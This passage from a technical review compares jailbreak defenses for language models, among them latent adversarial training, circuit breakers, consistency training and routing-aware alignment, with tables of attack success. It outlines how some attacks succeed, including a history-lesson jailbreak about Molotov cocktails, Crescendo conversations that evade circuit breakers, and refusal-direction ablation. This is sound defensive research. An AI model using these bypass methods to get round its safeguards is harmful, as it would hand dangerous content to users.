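Sheshadri and colleagues trained several versions of each model on the same triples of a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful reply. The triples contain no jailbreak prompts, so neither refusal training nor LAT had seen any of the attack families in the test. AutoPrompt, the least familiar of them, is an earlier relative of GCG. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, in percent, with StrongREJECT as the judge:

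| Measure | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and hidden-layer disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilled answers | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Average attack success | 19.6 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| MMLU score | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

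On this model, refusal training alone, which used the triples and an ordinary output-level loss, lowered the average attack success rate from 19.6% to 6.0%, about three quarters of the total reduction. Adding the disturbances removed about 70% of the remaining successes but lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points.

PAIR is the exception, as refusal training raised its success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, and only the version with disturbances brought it below the original. The increase is larger than the variation between training runs, but the starting figure depends heavily on the judge. HarmBench's classifier counted 54.0% of PAIR attacks on the original Llama 3 as successful. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the HarmBench judge gives higher rates overall but similar comparisons between methods.

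Training with disturbances also took nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training, because each step includes a search for the disturbance. The experiment doesn't show what refusal training would achieve with the same amount of computation.

### Separating the embedding and hidden-layer disturbances

The Llama 3 experiment added both kinds of disturbance at once. For Llama 2 7B, Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a version with embedding disturbances alone, and compared all of these with R2D2:

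| Measure | Original | Refusal training | R2D2 | With embedding disturbances | With embedding and hidden-layer disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 17.7 | 12.2 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Prefilled answers | 27.7 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| GCG | 16.8 | 21.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 20.8 | 10.2 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
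| Average attack success | 15.2 | 11.2 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 97.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 94.4 | 96.2 |
| Computation, relative to refusal training | – | 1 | 6,558 | 9 | 9 |

Embedding disturbances lowered the average from 11.2% to 1.7%, and hidden-layer disturbances lowered it further to 1.1%. Embedding disturbances therefore produced about 94% of the improvement over refusal training. The extra gain from the hidden layers is smaller than the uncertainty across three training runs for PAIR and prefilled answers, but it is clearer for GCG.

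Hidden-layer disturbances may still be effective. Embedding disturbances had already brought the rates close to zero, leaving little to improve, and no version used hidden-layer disturbances alone, which might have worked as well as embedding disturbances. But the Llama 2 results are much better evidence for training against small disturbances in general than for placing them deep in the model.

Refusal training contributed much less on Llama 2 than on Llama 3, where it accounted for most of the reduction. It lowered the Llama 2 average only from 15.2% to 11.2%, and its results varied widely between runs. So the advantage of internal training over refusal training depends on the model, and perhaps on the training that preserves ordinary behavior, which also differed between the two.

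### Hidden-layer disturbances on their own

Sheshadri and colleagues isolated the effect of disturbing hidden layers in an experiment on backdoors. A backdoor is a trigger, planted in a model during training, that makes it comply with harmful requests. They trained five models, each with a different trigger, using direct preference optimization (DPO), an output-level method that makes a preferred reply more likely relative to a rejected one. The training data contained harmful and harmless replies but no triggers. A second version of the training used the same data and added disturbances at four hidden layers.

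A separate model scored the replies, with higher scores for safer ones. When the trigger was present, the average score was −9.3 before training, −6.3 after DPO and 1.9 after DPO with disturbances. Without the trigger, the two trained versions scored nearly the same. For one of the five triggers, the model scored slightly lower after DPO alone than before training.

This is the study's best evidence that hidden-layer disturbances can protect against an input absent from training when output-level training on the same data does not. However, a planted trigger is a fixed string that someone has taught the model to respond to, while jailbreaks such as role-play or a gradual series of requests exploit behavior the model acquired in ordinary training.

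Another experiment tested whether disturbances help remove knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model to become worse at predicting text about biology and hacking, then gave it multiple-choice questions on the same subjects. With the output-level loss alone, the model answered 37.4% of the biology questions correctly. Adding disturbances lowered this to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But brief retraining on two examples raised the scores to 63.0% without disturbances and 55.4% with them, compared with 62.5% for the original model. Disturbances made the knowledge somewhat harder to recover, but most of it remained.

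The jailbreak defense was also incomplete. Sheshadri and colleagues found a prompt by hand that jailbroke the Llama 3 model trained with disturbances. The prompt mentioned a school lesson on twentieth-century history, asked about the history of Molotov cocktails and then asked how one is made. It resembles the past-tense questions that jailbroke several models with conventional safety training.

### Matching replies and matching activations

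Irpan and colleagues compared the two forms of consistency training, one that matches replies and one that matches activations. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the output. Chua and colleagues had introduced it to reduce biased reasoning. The developer first records the original model's reply y to the clean prompt, then trains the model to give the same reply to the wrapped prompt:

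L_BCT = −log P(y | wrapped prompt)

If the original model refuses the clean prompt, BCT is refusal training on jailbreaks, with refusals in the model's own words.

Activation consistency training (ACT) compares activations instead. Let h(t, l) be the activation of the model in training at position t and layer l on the wrapped prompt, and let h₀(t, l) be the original model's activation on the clean prompt. The loss is

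L_ACT = average over t and l of ‖h(t, l) − h₀(t, l)‖²

Training moves h toward h₀, which stays fixed. The loss is the squared distance between these two activations, which come from different prompts. RR's retain loss uses the unsquared distance between activations from the same prompt.

The two prompts have different lengths, so the method needs a rule for which positions to compare. Irpan and colleagues use the longest sequence of tokens that both prompts end with. This sequence can include the whole request when a role-play comes before it, but may include little more than the end-of-prompt marker when the added text comes after the request. ACT therefore has fewer positions to compare on jailbreaks that append text, although Irpan and colleagues found that it still gave some protection against them. Training on all positions made the model's behavior diverge.

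Before training with this loss, they tested whether matching activations could reduce sycophancy, in which a model adopts the user's opinion even when that opinion is wrong. They copied the activations from a clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the wrapped version. The model resisted the user's suggestion 86% of the time with activations copied at every layer, compared with 49% without copying. Copying them at only one layer gave 65%, which is why ACT compares activations at every layer.

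### BCT and ACT against jailbreaks

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues took harmful requests from HarmBench and wrapped them in role-plays, misleading text before or after the request, and long lists of harmless requests that hid the harmful one. They kept the pairs of clean and wrapped prompts in which a model refused the clean prompt but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. BCT and ACT used the same pairs, and both changed only the weights in the attention parts of the model.

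The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025, in percent. Attack success is the average over ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, and jailbreak attempts from WildGuardTest:

| Training | Attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1 | 88.3 |
| BCT | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| Both together | 6.6 | 75.7 |

BCT prevented far more jailbreaks than ACT. On ClearHarm alone, it lowered the attack success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%. ACT answered more of the harmless requests, which all resembled harmful ones. This difference is less certain because the test contained only 191 harmless requests and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (81.8% to 94.2% for ACT and 66.5% to 83.8% for BCT).

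Each method's balance between safety and helpfulness depends partly on its settings. Irpan and colleagues chose the settings using a score that combines the two. With some BCT settings, the model refused fewer harmless requests, but its safety improved less. Comparing the methods at equal helpfulness would show more clearly how much better BCT is. The researchers also left out the harmless examples that developers normally add to limit over-refusal, in order to isolate each method's effect.

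Adding ACT to BCT brought no benefit. Irpan and colleagues suggest that BCT's much stronger training signal overwhelmed ACT's, because the best setting for ACT gave its loss a very small weight. The combined run therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from a better balance between the two losses.

They also tested DPO on the same pairs, with the reply to the clean prompt as preferred and the reply to the wrapped prompt as rejected. DPO often reduced jailbreaks as much as BCT or more, but models trained with it usually refused more harmless requests. On this data, then, two output-level methods prevented jailbreaks better than the internal one.

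Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. BCT moved the activations on clean and wrapped prompts farther apart, so it is not an indirect way of matching them. ACT brought the activations closer together but barely reduced BCT's loss. The researchers did not repeat this measurement for jailbreaks.

The test mixed seen and unseen jailbreaks, and the averages combine the two. BCT's average attack success rate of 5.7% shows that output-level training can generalize to new requests and at least some variation in the attacks, but it doesn't measure how often unseen families of jailbreaks succeed.

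### Matching attention and MLP states

Gautam and colleagues added two internal targets. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier positions, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) makes the vectors inside the MLP point in the same direction on clean and wrapped prompts. Attention consistency training (AttCT) makes the model distribute its attention over the shared text the same way for both prompts.

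They applied BCT and the two new methods to jailbreaks on five open-weight models, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families. The training set began with 400 harmful requests, each in four wrappers. After the same kind of filtering as in the earlier study, between 65 and 175 requests remained per model. The figures are average attack success rates over the five models, in percent:

| Source of requests | Before training | BCT | MLPCT | AttCT |
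|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClearHarm | 35.4 | 36.2 | 37.0 | 27.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 23.4 | 22.6 | 23.6 | 16.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 22.8 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

AttCT noticeably lowered attack success for only two of the three sources, and BCT and MLPCT made almost no difference. The averages reported for ACT are not usable evidence because the study's tables are inconsistent. A summary table gives ACT exactly the same three averages as BCT, but according to the table of results by model, which omits ACT, the researchers did not evaluate it on jailbreaks.

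AttCT's average combines opposite effects on different models. On ClearHarm, it reduced attack success from 51% to 23% for Gemma 3 4B and from 49% to 24% for Gemma 3 27B. Attacks rarely succeeded against Qwen 3 4B before training, with rates of 2% to 6% across the three sources, but AttCT raised those rates to between 22% and 27%. Applying AttCT to an already cautious model could therefore make it much less safe.

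It's also unclear why AttCT works. Gautam and colleagues first suspected that jailbreaks succeed by drawing the model's attention from the request to the wrapper. In Llama 3.1 8B and two models not in the jailbreak table, harmful wrappers redirected attention, but by about as much when the model refused as when it complied.

### Prefilled answers and longer conversations

The internal targets failed on prefilled answers. Gautam and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B on prefilled answers to ClearHarm requests and tested them on 50 requests from another dataset. They measured how much the prefilled text increased compliance, in percentage points:

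| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 36 |
| ACT | 50 | 80 |
| AttCT | 46 | 36 |
| BCT | 0 | 0 |
| MLPCT combined with BCT | 0 | 0 |

A transformer's activation at any position depends only on the text up to that point. A prefilled answer comes after the prompt, so the clean and wrapped versions have identical activations on the prompt, and a loss that compares them there is zero from the start. The internal methods failed because they measured the wrong positions, and activations could still carry useful information about the attack. This explanation fits the small changes for Llama, but it is hard to reconcile with ACT's increase to 80 points on Gemma.

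BCT compares the model's output probabilities at each position of the prefilled answer with those at the start of its reply to the clean prompt. The version in this experiment also included some training on refusals from a separate dataset, so the comparison between methods isn't fully matched. Every method in the table was trained on prefilled answers, so they are a seen attack family.

The three internal methods also did badly in a test with no harmful requests. Gautam and colleagues had a user reject Gemma 3 27B's answers for 20 turns and asked another model to rate how much distress its replies expressed. On ordinary user requests, 62.4% of the original model's replies at the last turn scored at least 5 out of 10. BCT reduced this to 0%, while the internal methods raised it to between 84.8% and 89.6%. On math puzzles, BCT again reduced the rate to 0%, while the internal methods left it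 close to the original 89.3%.

The clean prompt contains only the original question, so most of the conversation has no counterpart in it. The internal losses therefore lack suitable target activations, whereas BCT needs only a calm reply as its training target.

A third experiment used facts about a person's life to get a model to take on that person's role. The facts were harmless individually, but 32 of them led a Gemma model to adopt a harmful persona 93% of the time. Gautam and colleagues trained on 200 examples about Hitler and tested 44 personas. BCT and MLPCT eliminated adoption of all 44, while ACT reduced it to 39% for harmful personas and AttCT to 49%. Unlike BCT, MLPCT lowered the average safety score of replies under harmless personas from 90 to 60 out of 100. Output-level training thus generalized from one persona to 43 others, though all were tested with the same kind of attack.

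### Training on one problem and testing on another

The cross-threat experiment comes closer to testing unseen attacks. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B on one problem and tested it on the others. The sycophancy figure is relative to the original model, the frustration score runs from 0 to 10, and lower is better in every column:

| Training | Sycophancy | ClearHarm attack success | Frustration score | Added compliance from prefilled answers |
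|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| MLPCT on sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| BCT on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| BCT on frustration | 0.94 | Unclear | 0.54 | 40 points |

BCT on jailbreaks reduced the effect of prefilled answers by about a third, even though it did not help against the jailbreaks it was meant to stop. MLPCT on sycophancy achieved the same reduction without any harmful requests in its training data. Some protection can therefore transfer between problems with either output-level or internal training. But each row tests only one method, on a different problem, so the table cannot show which kind of training transfers better.

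It is unclear whether frustration training made Gemma more or less safe, because Gautam and colleagues report 0.87 as the attack success rate after training in one place and as the share of harmful requests refused in another. The first would mean that the training made Gemma much less safe and the second that it made Gemma much safer, and they draw both conclusions.

The models trained on frustration were also tested on the persona attack, which was not in their training data. When the facts came before the question, output-level training (BCT) raised the average safety score over five personas from 52.6 to 62.5, while the internal methods barely changed it. When the facts came after the question, BCT lowered the score from 77.8 to 48.0, and the internal methods again had little effect.

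### Why the two consistency studies disagree

In these studies, output-level and internal consistency training changed models in different ways. Gautam and colleagues measured the average change that each method made to the activations of Gemma 3 4B on sycophancy prompts. In a middle layer, the three internal methods, ACT, MLPCT and AttCT, shifted activations in similar directions (average cosine 0.75 to 0.79). The shift from BCT, the output-level method, was nearly at right angles to theirs, and in a later layer it pointed partly the opposite way.

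The two studies differ on how the methods compare. Irpan and colleagues found BCT far better than ACT against jailbreaks and about equal to it against sycophancy. In the later study, BCT had no clear effect on jailbreaks and was much weaker than ACT against sycophancy. It left 78% of the original bias on held-out questions, compared with 4% for ACT and 2% for AttCT.

The choice of models does not explain this, because both studies include Gemma 3 4B and 27B. Irpan and colleagues report that every method they tried made these models significantly safer. Several differences in the training could matter more:

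- The earlier study had 830 to 1,330 jailbreak examples per model, and the later one drew on 65 to 175 requests.
- Irpan and colleagues trained the attention weights directly and searched for a good learning rate for each method. Gautam and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters for 500 steps.
- ACT in the earlier study compared only the shared ending of the two prompts, while the new internal methods compared all the text they had in common.

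BCT's weak results on both jailbreaks and sycophancy suggest it may have had too little training in the later study. In that case, the jailbreak results would reflect the training setup more than output-level training in general. The wider comparison of shared text might also have helped the internal methods. Neither study varied these factors in a way that would settle the question.

Gautam and colleagues conclude that internal targets suit attacks that wrap a request in misleading text, and that output targets suit problems that develop over a whole reply or conversation. The prefilled-answer and frustration results support the claim about output targets. The claim about internal targets is well supported for sycophancy, but for jailbreaks only the AttCT results support it, and it conflicts with the earlier results on Gemini.

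### What carries over to circuit breakers and LAT

ACT shares little with RR or LAT beyond its use of activations:

| | ACT | RR | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts in training | Yes | No | No |
| Where the loss applies | Text shared by the clean and wrapped prompts | Harmful and harmless text, including answers | The model's replies |
| Effect sought | Activations like those on the plain request | Activations on harmful text unlike the original ones | Refusal despite disturbed activations |

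ACT and RR push activations in opposite directions. If the original activation is (3, 4) and the new one is (4, 3), ACT's loss falls as the new vector approaches (3, 4), while RR's rerouting loss on harmful text falls as the new vector turns away from it. ACT also relies on the original model to refuse the plain request, whereas RR can protect a model that has had little refusal training.

RR and LAT do not share ACT's failure on prefilled answers either. RR computes its loss on the text of harmful answers, where a prefilled attack takes effect, and it reduced that attack's success by about 95% in the original evaluation. LAT disturbs only the prompt's activations, but its loss covers the reply, and on Llama 3 the attack succeeded half as often after LAT as after refusal training. ACT's weak results against jailbreaks are therefore evidence about only one way of matching activations and do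 not show that internal training in general is inferior.

The same-data comparisons favor adding LAT's disturbances to refusal training, and most of the measured gain on Llama 2 came from disturbing the embeddings. None of these studies trained a model with RR, so they offer no direct evidence about it. The triples from Sheshadri and colleagues could be used to compare RR with refusal training. RR would use the harmful replies as its circuit breaker set and the refusals as part of its retain set, while refusal training would use the same texts with its usual loss.

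## Multi-turn attacks and measurements inside the models

The argument for circuit breakers assumes that different attacks lead to similar harmful activations. Attack success rates measure only how often a model gives harmful replies, so they can't test this directly. Some researchers have recorded activations while a model is under attack, which can show that a pattern accompanies successful jailbreaks. Showing that the pattern affects the outcome requires changing the activations, or the parts of the model that produce them, and checking whether the replies change too, as other researchers have done.

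### Activations as a circuit breaker takes effect

Zou and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with its RR version while both models read the prefilled opening of an answer about making an illegal drug. At each token, they measured the cosine between the two models' activations and the norm (length) of those activations. Both measures changed little at layer 5 but shifted sharply from layer 10, while the models were still reading the prefilled words.

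A prefilled opening about a bomb had a similar effect, but the activations lengthened much more at layer 20 than at layer 10. With Mistral, putting hyphens between the letters of the drug's name delayed the effect. The cosines fell only slightly, and the activations in later layers became much longer only after the model had started writing.

These measurements show that RR changes activations on harmful text as intended, even for an attack left out of training. The training loss applies at layers 10 and 20, so a shift beginning at layer 10 is expected. The evidence for a shared harmful state is weaker, because every example is a prefilled answer containing openly harmful words like those in the training data. A better test would compare the same measurements across role-plays, optimized suffixes and gradual conversations.

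### Jailbreaks that transfer between similar models

A jailbreak written for one model sometimes works on another. If jailbreaks exploit the way models represent text, they should transfer best between models with similar representations. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open-weight models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They then sampled ten replies to each prompt from every model. A prompt's strength was its average StrongREJECT score over the ten replies, and the prompt counted as a success if its highest score was at least 0.5.

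They measured similarity on 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they took the activation at the last token, about four fifths of the way through the layers, and found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. If G and G′ are the sets of neighboring pairs in two models, the models' similarity is

m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

If two models agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbors for every prompt, m would be 50/150, or about 0.33.

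Angell and colleagues then tested how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. The prediction was never poor between highly similar models, but between less similar models it was good for some pairs and poor for others. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models are that large, and three of them are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

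They also ran three experiments that made models more alike. In one, they trained a Qwen model on a Llama model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, along with some of the Qwen model's own refusals. The two models' representations became more similar, and jailbreaks that worked on the Qwen model transferred better to the Llama model. This is causal evidence that training one model to imitate another's harmless answers makes jailbreaks transfer better from the first to the second. It is weaker evidence that the similar representations caused the improvement, because the training also changes how the model writes and what it knows.

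The study supports the idea that jailbreaks exploit something models have in common. But it tests whether each jailbreak transfers from one model to another, while circuit breakers depend on many different jailbreaks producing similar activations within one model. Jailbreaks could transfer between two similar models even if the models shared a separate weakness for each attack family.

### Gradual requests against circuit breakers

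Conversations that approach a harmful request gradually are a harder test of the shared-state assumption. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama 3 8B and its RR version with Crescendo, which builds on the model's own replies. One of their conversations began with how the Finns defended themselves in the Winter War of 1939–1940 and reached how to make Molotov cocktails in four questions.

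For the success rates, they automated the attack. One language model wrote the messages and another scored the replies, with up to ten turns per conversation and up to ten chances to go back and try a different message. They made 20 attempts at each of ten harmful requests. The table shows the overall attack success rates and those for the five requests they later studied in detail, in percent:

| Request | Llama 3, original | Llama 3 with RR |
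|---|---|---|
| Molotov cocktail manual | 55.6 | 7.1 |
| Post promoting self-harm | 68.8 | 38.5 |
| Recipe for an illegal drug | 23.5 | 23.1 |
| Phishing email | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Converting a firearm to automatic fire | 52.9 | 62.5 |
| All ten requests | 64.2 | 54.2 |

RR lowered the overall rate by about 16%, compared with 90% across the ten conditions in its original evaluation. With at most 200 attempts per model, even this reduction could partly be due to chance. The scoring model's results also sometimes didn't match the researchers' definition of success, so the researchers carried out the five attacks for their analysis of the models' internals by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier research in which people also bypassed circuit breakers with multi-turn jailbreaks written by hand.

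### Harmful replies with harmless-looking activations

Bullwinkel and colleagues then looked inside the models for the reason. They took the final harmful reply from each of the five conversations and ran it through the model, first after the last question alone, then with one earlier exchange added, and so on until the whole conversation was restored. The reply stayed the same, so any difference in the activations for it had to come from the context.

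To classify these activations, they trained a probe for each model on 2,400 examples from RR's harmful training set and 2,400 from its retain set. On single-turn test data, the probes correctly labeled 99.7% of tokens for the original model and 99.9% for the RR model.

As the researchers restored more of the conversation, the probes tended to classify fewer tokens of the reply as harmful. The largest drop usually came with the first added exchange. With the full conversation, the activations in both the original and the RR model were closer to the harmless training examples than to the harmful ones. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct harmful request and kept the reply the same, the probes classified substantially more of its tokens as harmful.

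This would explain why the circuit breaker does not trigger. The adapters learned to redirect only activations like those produced by the harmful training set. If the conversation keeps the reply's activations close to those produced by the retain set, the adapters do little, and the later layers receive nearly the same vectors as in the original model. The model then writes the answer the original would have written, even if it is harmful.

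Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two further tests to see which parts of the conversation matter. In the first, they put the entire history into a single user message. The probe results were nearly identical, and four of the five attacks still worked, so the weakness seems to come more from what the context contains than from the number of turns. In the second, they blocked the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier replies. This made the activations look more harmful in some conversations but had much less effect in others, which suggests that the user's questions mattered more in those.

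The researchers varied the context and kept the reply fixed, so the context caused the change in activations. They did not test whether this change caused the jailbreak to succeed. All five conversations had already worked against the RR model, with no failed ones for comparison. One test would be to push the activations back toward the harmful region during a Crescendo conversation and see whether the reply breaks down.

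It's also unclear what the probes detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the results might reflect some other difference between Crescendo conversations and the single-turn training data. The high test accuracy doesn't settle this, because they split the data by token and the same reply could contribute tokens to both the training and test data.

Zou and colleagues limited their robustness claim to single-turn conversations, so the Crescendo results don't contradict it. But the results do count against the broader argument that blocking one harmful representation stops every attack that leads to the same harmful output.

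### Safer replies from unrepaired experts

Training a model only on its replies can also leave its harmful processes in place. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in mixture-of-experts models, where part of the internal path is easy to observe. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. OLMoE, the main model tested, has 16 layers with 64 experts each.

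Fine-tuning a mixture-of-experts model to refuse jailbreaks can change the experts that were producing harmful answers, or it can change the router so that jailbreaks reach other experts. Changing only the router leaves the harmful experts intact, and a new attack might reach them again.

To tell these apart, Liang and colleagues recorded which experts the original model used while reading each jailbreak. They then forced the fine-tuned model to use the same experts while it read the prompt, and let it write its reply freely. They did the same with their own method, routing-aware safety alignment (RASA). FlipAttack scrambles the characters of a request, DeepInception hides it in nested stories and Persuasion rewrites it as an appeal. The figures are the shares of replies judged harmless:

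| Attack | Original model | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, original routing | RASA | RASA, original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Restoring the original routing made the replies more harmful, removing between half and three quarters of the safety improvement from full fine-tuning. Because the researchers changed the routing directly, this is causal evidence. It suggests that output-level training had mostly steered jailbreaks away from harmful experts instead of repairing them. Training did repair them somewhat, since the fine-tuned model remained safer than the original even with the original routing.

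However, restoring the routing disturbed the fully fine-tuned model more than the RASA model, because full fine-tuning had changed the routing about five to nine times as much. Forcing a random routing change of the same size would show how much of the damage came from the disturbance itself.

RASA starts with pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request, one plain and refused, the other a jailbreak that works. For each expert e in layer l, it calculates

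Δ = P(expert active | jailbreak) − P(expert active | plain request)

An expert that is active for 40% of the jailbreaks and 15% of the plain requests has a Δ of 0.25. RASA selects the 10% to 15% of experts with the highest Δ and trains only those to refuse, keeping the router fixed. It then trains the router to treat the jailbreaks like the plain requests.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether these experts caused the improvement. Restoring the experts' original weights lowered the harmless share from 1.00 to 0.31, while doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 0.92. Copying the repaired experts into the original model raised that model's harmless share from 0.10 to 0.74.

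RASA trains the experts with an ordinary output-level loss on refusals, so the study does not compare output-level with representation-level training. Its results show that training can lower an output-level loss while doing little to repair the experts behind the harmful answers, and that the same kind of loss can repair them when training targets the right weights. None of the models in the study was trained with RR or LAT.

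### Shared experts but little shared protection

The experts that RASA selects can also be used to test whether different attacks use the same parts of the model. For each pair of attacks, Liang and colleagues divided the number of experts selected for both by the number selected for either. The ratios were 0.31 to 0.38, compared with about 0.07 for random sets. If the sets are equal in size, any two attacks shared about half of their selected experts.

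Despite this partial overlap in experts, training on one attack did little to protect the models against others. Liang and colleagues trained OLMoE and a Qwen 3 model on one attack at a time and tested each on the other two, giving 12 results on unseen attacks. The harmless share rose in six and fell in six, and only two of the increases were larger than 0.10. Training Qwen on FlipAttack raised its harmless share on DeepInception from 0.04 to 0.50, but training it on Persuasion left its share on FlipAttack at zero.

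Full fine-tuning did much better on unseen attacks, but it made the model much less useful. After training on FlipAttack alone, OLMoE gave harmless replies to nearly all DeepInception and Persuasion attacks. It also refused 72% of the harmless requests in the over-refusal test, compared with 12% after RASA. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from the original model's 62% to 19%. Much of this apparent generalization may come from the model refusing anything that sounds risky.

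### How LAT changes the encoding of refusal

LAT trains a model to keep refusing when its activations are disturbed. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* reports that it made refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat depend on less of the model, although such training might be expected to do the opposite. The study compared the original model with a version trained against embedding disturbances and another trained with LAT at the fourth layer.

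For each version, the researchers took the average activation on 100 harmful instructions and subtracted the average on 100 harmless ones, using the last token at layer 14. The resulting vector, scaled to length 1, is the refusal direction r. They then attacked the model by removing this direction from its activations x at every layer and token:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

Removing the direction r = (1, 0) from x = (3, 4) leaves x′ = (0, 4). With each model's own refusal direction removed, the original model refused 20.4% of 520 harmful requests, the embedding-trained model 38.1% and the LAT model 16.9%. The 95% confidence intervals for the original and LAT models overlap, so LAT may not have made the model more vulnerable to this attack. But LAT clearly did worse than embedding-space training.

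After LAT, the two main directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between activations on harmful and harmless instructions, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding-space training. Removing the refusal direction found in the LAT model was also the most effective attack on the other two models. LAT seems to have made refusal easier to capture with a single vector, which helps an attacker who can edit the activations.

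The researchers changed the activations and measured the replies, so the result is causal evidence that refusal still depended heavily on one direction after LAT. It doesn't show that jailbreak prompts exploit the same direction. The disturbances in LAT training are limited in size and covered only one layer here, while the attack acts on all layers and removes the whole component along r. The study covers one model, and a model trained with the targeted version of LAT that Sheshadri and colleagues used at four layers might encode refusal differently.

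### Adding multi-turn conversations to training

*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn interactions with language models, reports that effective defenses against multi-turn jailbreaks are scarce. Liang and colleagues used RASA to train models on successful attacks from a dataset of multi-turn jailbreaks written by people. On held-out conversations from the same dataset, the share of harmless replies rose from 18% to 68% for OLMoE and from 6% to 76% for Qwen. After this training, OLMoE refused 14% of harmless requests and Qwen refused 12%.

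The messages in those conversations were fixed in advance. Liang and colleagues also used X-Teaming, in which several language models plan an attack and revise it after each reply. The original OLMoE gave no harmless replies under this attack, and RASA training on single-turn jailbreaks raised the share of harmless replies to 0.20. A version trained on whole X-Teaming conversations, with a refusal in place of the last reply, reached between 0.45 and 0.55, so about half of the attacks still succeeded even though the model had trained on the same attack family.

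Training circuit breakers on conversations makes over-refusal harder to avoid. A harmful conversation can consist almost entirely of messages that would be harmless elsewhere, so the activations that training should disrupt may be close to those it should preserve. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with some existing defenses became more robust to multi-turn jailbreaks but refused more harmless requests or lost general ability. The researchers attribute this to a poorly placed boundary between harmful and harmless activations, with the models treating activations on harmless but sensitive requests as harmful.

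X-Boundary extends circuit breaking with single-turn and multi-turn training examples and a loss that pushes harmful activations away from activations for harmless requests that look harmful. *X-Boundary* reports better protection than earlier methods against both single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks, with about 20% less over-refusal and almost no loss of general ability. These results suggest that separating the two kinds of activation more clearly can reduce the side effects of multi-turn training.

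*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) interferes with the attacker's feedback and leaves the model unchanged. Many automated multi-turn attacks use a judge model to score each reply, then use the score to revise the next message. D-Judge rewrites the replies so that they keep their meaning but look more harmful to the judge, which may lead the attack in the wrong direction or make it stop too early. D-Judge and circuit breakers together gave better protection than either alone. The method depends on misleading an automated judge, so it would probably work less well against a person who reads the replies and decides what to ask next.

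## Safety labels written by weaker models

The quality of the examples and their labels limits how well training on harmful examples works. Language models now write much of this data, and the model that writes it may be less capable than the one trained on it. The weaker model's mistakes then become part of the stronger model's training.

### Where the LAT and RR data came from

Sheshadri and colleagues built their triples with three 7-billion-parameter models. They gave Mistral 7B examples of harmful requests and had it write more, then grouped similar requests and drew one from each group. Zephyr 7B Beta, a version of Mistral 7B that answers user requests helpfully, wrote the harmful replies. Llama 2 7B Chat, instructed to refuse, wrote the refusals.

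They also used this approach to train Llama 3 8B, which scores 63.8% on MMLU compared with 46.4% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The training stopped most of the attacks that had worked on Llama 3, so refusals from a less capable model can support a strong defense. But writing a refusal takes little ability, and attacks had succeeded somewhat less often on Llama 2 than on Llama 3 before this training.

An uncensored language model wrote RR's harmful text, but Zou and colleagues do not name it, so readers cannot tell whether it was weaker than Llama 3 8B. For the tool-call data, a language model wrote harmful requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo carried them out as function calls. For the image data, LLaVA-Mistral-7B described photographs, and an uncensored model wrote harmful requests and answers based on the descriptions.

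Both projects labeled a text harmful because the developers had asked a model for harmful text, not because a model had judged it harmful. Such a label is wrong if the generator refuses or writes something harmless instead. The data can also have gaps, because a generator may write little about harms it knows little about.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

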